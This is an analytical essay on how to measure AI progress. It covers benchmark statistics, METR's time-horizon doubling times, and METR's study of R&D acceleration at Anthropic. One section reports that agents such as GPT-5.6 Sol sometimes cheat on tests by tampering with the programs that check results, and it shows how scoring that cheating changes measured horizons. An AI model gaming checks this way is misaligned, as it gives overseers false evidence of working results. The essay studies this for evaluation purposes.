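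The critics have the better case against the charge of retreating. The demand for robustness is much older than today's models. Critics also had reason to doubt the Turing test before GPT-4.5 did well on it, because Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot, had reportedly passed by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges.

The critics are less convincing when they discount particular successes. They say that the proofs AI had found for some open problems mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That may have been fair in early 2026, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which was among the most famous open problems in mathematics when Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. A critic would need a different reason to discount that proof, such as Alpöge's help.

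Daniel Story, a reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. They then accuse critics of an "anthropocentric bias" for expecting a machine to control a body, which humans also do. Leaving out physical skills may be sensible, but doing so after adopting the broader definition makes the standard easier to meet.

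In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by output at all. A large enough table of prepared answers could hold a conversation without any intelligence, so he thinks it also matters how a system produces its answers. Philosophers made this objection long before any machine passed the Turing test, so it isn't an example of moving the standard. But it has little bearing on whether people need to supervise AI, which depends on how often the system makes mistakes, however it produces its answers.

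Evidence about how models handle uncertainty is more useful for that purpose. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. Someone relying on the ratings would get no warning about which ones to check.

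Neither side's conclusion settles how much supervision AI needs. If Chen and colleagues are right, models are intelligent in the way people are, but intelligent people have their work checked too, particularly when they are new to a job. A model could file receipts accurately enough that nobody needs to check them, even if the critics are right.

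## Judging progress over a few months

How soon people can stop checking their AI assistants' work depends on how fast models improve, and much of the debate about that pace relies on a few months of data. Over such a short period, changes to the test can easily affect scores more than changes to the models do.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether a newer model is better, a researcher has to keep five other things the same.

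| Held fixed | How the comparison can mislead otherwise |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The newer model gets easier tasks, so its score rises without any gain in ability |
| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes in METR's old test software and 164 minutes in the new |
| Budget | In a single harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum |
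| Scoring | The same GPT-6 Astra attempts at ShellBench's errands scored 62.5% under strict rules and 74.7% under lenient ones |
| Date | The starting point is an unusually weak model, or one side includes models that the public can't use yet |

The harness figures come from METR, which ran five models on the same tasks in its own software, Vivaria, and in Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, before replacing Vivaria with Inspect. Chance probably explains part of the difference. The figure for OpenAI's o3 went the other way, falling from 94 minutes to 78, and only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference between the systems.

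The researcher should choose the dates before seeing the scores, because otherwise she can make progress look fast or slow by moving the starting month. She also has to decide whether a model counts from the day its developer first uses it or the day it goes on sale.

For its own chart, METR tries each new model on a small set of tasks and picks a harness that suits it, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the harness can differ between models. This is a reasonable way to find out what each model can do at its best, but some of the growth on the chart may come from better harnesses. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters and verification software, rather than from scaling up the models. Users benefit either way, but if he is right, the chart exaggerates how much the models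 themselves have improved.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a small gain

Suppose an assistant can do 60% of everyday tasks and its successor can do 65%. A researcher would need about 1,470 independent tasks per model to detect the difference reliably. By the usual standards, that means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting a real one. The formula is:

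n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the constant 7.85 comes from the two standards. For the example, the result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470.

ShellBench has 100 tasks, and testing each model on that many would give only about an 11% chance of detecting this gain. Larger gains are much easier to detect, because the formula for the number of tasks needed divides by the square of the gap. About 80 tasks per model would be enough to tell a score of 60% from one of 80%.

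The researcher can manage with fewer tasks by giving both models the same ones. A task that both models pass, or both fail, tells her nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If the newer model alone passes a share b of the tasks and the older one alone passes a share c, the number of tasks becomes:

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The table applies this to the same five-point gain.

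| Only the newer model passes | Only the older model passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | about 1,470 |
| 15% | 10% | about 780 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |

The first row applies if one model's success on a task is unrelated to the other's, in which case sharing the tasks saves nothing. The same tasks will usually be hard for two models from the same company, so the lower rows are more realistic.

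A model tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so rerunning them improves an estimate of its general success rate much less than adding new tasks does. Given the pattern METR found for GPT-5, six runs on each of 100 tasks give about as precise an estimate as one run on each of 140 tasks, so a test-maker who reports 600 attempts may have much less evidence than it seems.

### Why METR's doubling times differ

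By May 2026 METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the leading models, and METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November added much longer tasks. Citing figures from The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

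The "week" is less certain than METR's shorter times. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, and timing people on such long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The new doubling time is hard to compare with those that METR gave in January, which themselves range from 89 to 196 days.

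| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The starting year makes the largest difference. On the January tasks, horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and about 17-fold with one of 89 days. A later start gives more weight to recent, faster progress, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusual model can change the result more. Lee wrote in April that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

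The choice of tasks also affects measured progress. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The same models now showed a steeper trend, because the estimates fell for earlier models and rose for later ones.

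In March METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical method, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the January rate.

Because the tasks, the models and the statistical method have changed, a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) can't fairly be read as a slowdown from January's 89 days or a dramatic acceleration from the long-run 196 days. To measure a change of pace, METR would have to fit the trend to the same tasks over two periods of equal length.

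Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain timings and people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

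The trend is more reliable because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, leaving the growth rate from one model to the next unchanged. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the trend. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the growth in horizons would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

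### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR got three very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in June 2026, depending on how it counted cheating in the same tests. An agent cheats when it gets a task marked as passed without doing it as intended, for example by tampering with the program that checks the result.

| How cheating counts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
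| Left out of the results | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

The choice of rule makes the highest figure at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

Small differences in success rates can produce gaps like this. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 40, failing in 40 and cheating in 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if researchers exclude those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. With a shallow curve (a steepness of 0.5 in METR's formula), these rates give horizons of 4.4, 10 and 22.5 hours. The longest tasks in the suite METR was using took people about 30 hours, so its two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also depend on extending the curve far beyond the data.

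The right way to score cheating depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how much to supervise an agent should count it as failure, because she still doesn't have the working program she asked for. But that rule may understate the agent's skill, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work without one. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming either that the agent could have done the work or that it couldn't, but it can distort the result if agents cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest.

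A comparison over time needs to score every model by the same rule. Scoring an older model leniently and a newer one strictly could make a large improvement look like a decline.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most influential evidence that the pace of progress has recently changed comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They conclude in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

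The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace of 1, so without it Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster.

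Some of the evidence for how much of the progress is due to AI is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Staff also said that AI was mainly helping researchers, not doing research on its own.

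Outsiders can't check the rest. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

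Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Because of the redactions, outsiders have only the index and METR's word to rely on, though this doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

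#### Which models are on the chart

The acceleration measured by the index depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. The blogger thezvi finds METR's conclusion unsurprising but concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same rate as before.

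dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several different subsets of the models. A single jump at Mythos doesn't fit the full data well, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate does. That account implies a smaller lasting acceleration than METR's 1.9, and a forecast for the end of 2027 would differ considerably depending on which of the two it used.

#### Spending and catching up

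According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that much of the speed-up seems to come from money and other resources growing faster than before. They don't settle how large AI's share was.

METR's finding about computing power answers only part of this objection. Anthropic could have increased its training runs at the same rate as before while raising its spending on staff, data or experiments faster. The two explanations may also overlap, since AI assistance costs money. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices in October. An economist might count this as spending, while METR would count the resulting work as a contribution from AI.

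Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR accepts that the company's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. For a rough comparison, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index after August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. That is 17% faster, far from a doubling, but the periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration.

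METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the change. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and Anthropic's index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects outside tests. Overall, some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but the evidence doesn't establish how large it is or that AI caused most of it.

### Fast progress on tests and slow progress at work

Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it can rise steeply while progress on staff tasks stays slow, as Naam argues it has at 80% reliability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. Progress there may not have sped up, but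 Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a change reliably.

Staff tasks often combine a part that a program can check with a part that it can't. Suppose a job requires working code and a correct understanding of what a colleague wants, and that these succeed or fail independently. An older model writes working code 80% of the time and a newer one 98% of the time, but both understand the request only half the time.

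| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Code works | 80% | 98% |
| Model understands the request | 50% | 50% |
| Job succeeds | 40% | 49% |

On the coding alone, the odds of success rise from 4:1 to 49:1. Under METR's formula with a steepness of 1, that is a twelvefold increase in the time horizon. The colleague sees the share of successful jobs rise by nine percentage points and still has to check every job. If the next model improved only the code, its success rate on whole jobs could not exceed 50%, however long its coding horizon became.

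The leading models fall short on work of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. The result shows a gap between test scores and usable work at one point in time, but not whether that gap is growing.

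How fast progress looks also depends on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If a model's success rate goes from 50% to 80% and then to 94%, progress seems to slow in percentage points, from a gain of 30 to a gain of 14, but it looks steady in odds of success, which roughly quadrupled both times. Neither measure shows how much the change matters to users. Going from 94% to 99.9% would add less than 6 points, but it might let people stop checking the model's work.

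### Flat months and single jumps

Even steady progress can look uneven over a few months. Suppose horizons double every four months and a researcher compares two leading models released three months apart. The newer model's horizon should be about 1.7 times as long. If her comparison has a typical error of a factor of two, the newer model will look no better 23% of the time and more than three times as good 20% of the time. She could report a plateau or a breakthrough even though progress was steady.

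METR's results in early 2026 included both a rapid gain and an apparent stall. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, compared with 4.9 for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier, which implies a doubling about every two months. In April METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at around six hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at about 17 hours. Anyone who looked only at the April results might have thought progress had stalled.

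In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, after the first of these jumps, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, so that jump alone was weak evidence. But if GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a working week, she was right to revise her forecast upwards.

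Marcus was more cautious about Mythos. He pointed out that its position on METR's chart depended on a 50% success rate in software tasks, and that the model was not far from the existing trend on the broader Epoch index. Its time horizon at 80% success also rose, so the gain wasn't limited to tasks it completed only half the time. But his objection still holds for success rates of 95% or 99%, which METR hasn't measured and which many users would need before they stopped checking the model's work.

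Forecasts can magnify small differences of this kind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi expects rapid progress but asks whether people who revised their forecasts after the Anthropic study were too sensitive to the exact points on its chart. A horizon of 40 hours reaches 640 hours in a year if it doubles every three months, but about 210 if it doubles every five.

A few months of flat scores can't establish a capability ceiling, because they may cover only one generation of models. Even a long plateau can end, as the one on ARC-AGI-1 did after five years. If scores on a fair test rise by more than the test's error, the old level was not a ceiling. There could still be a ceiling at a higher level, or on tasks the test leaves out.
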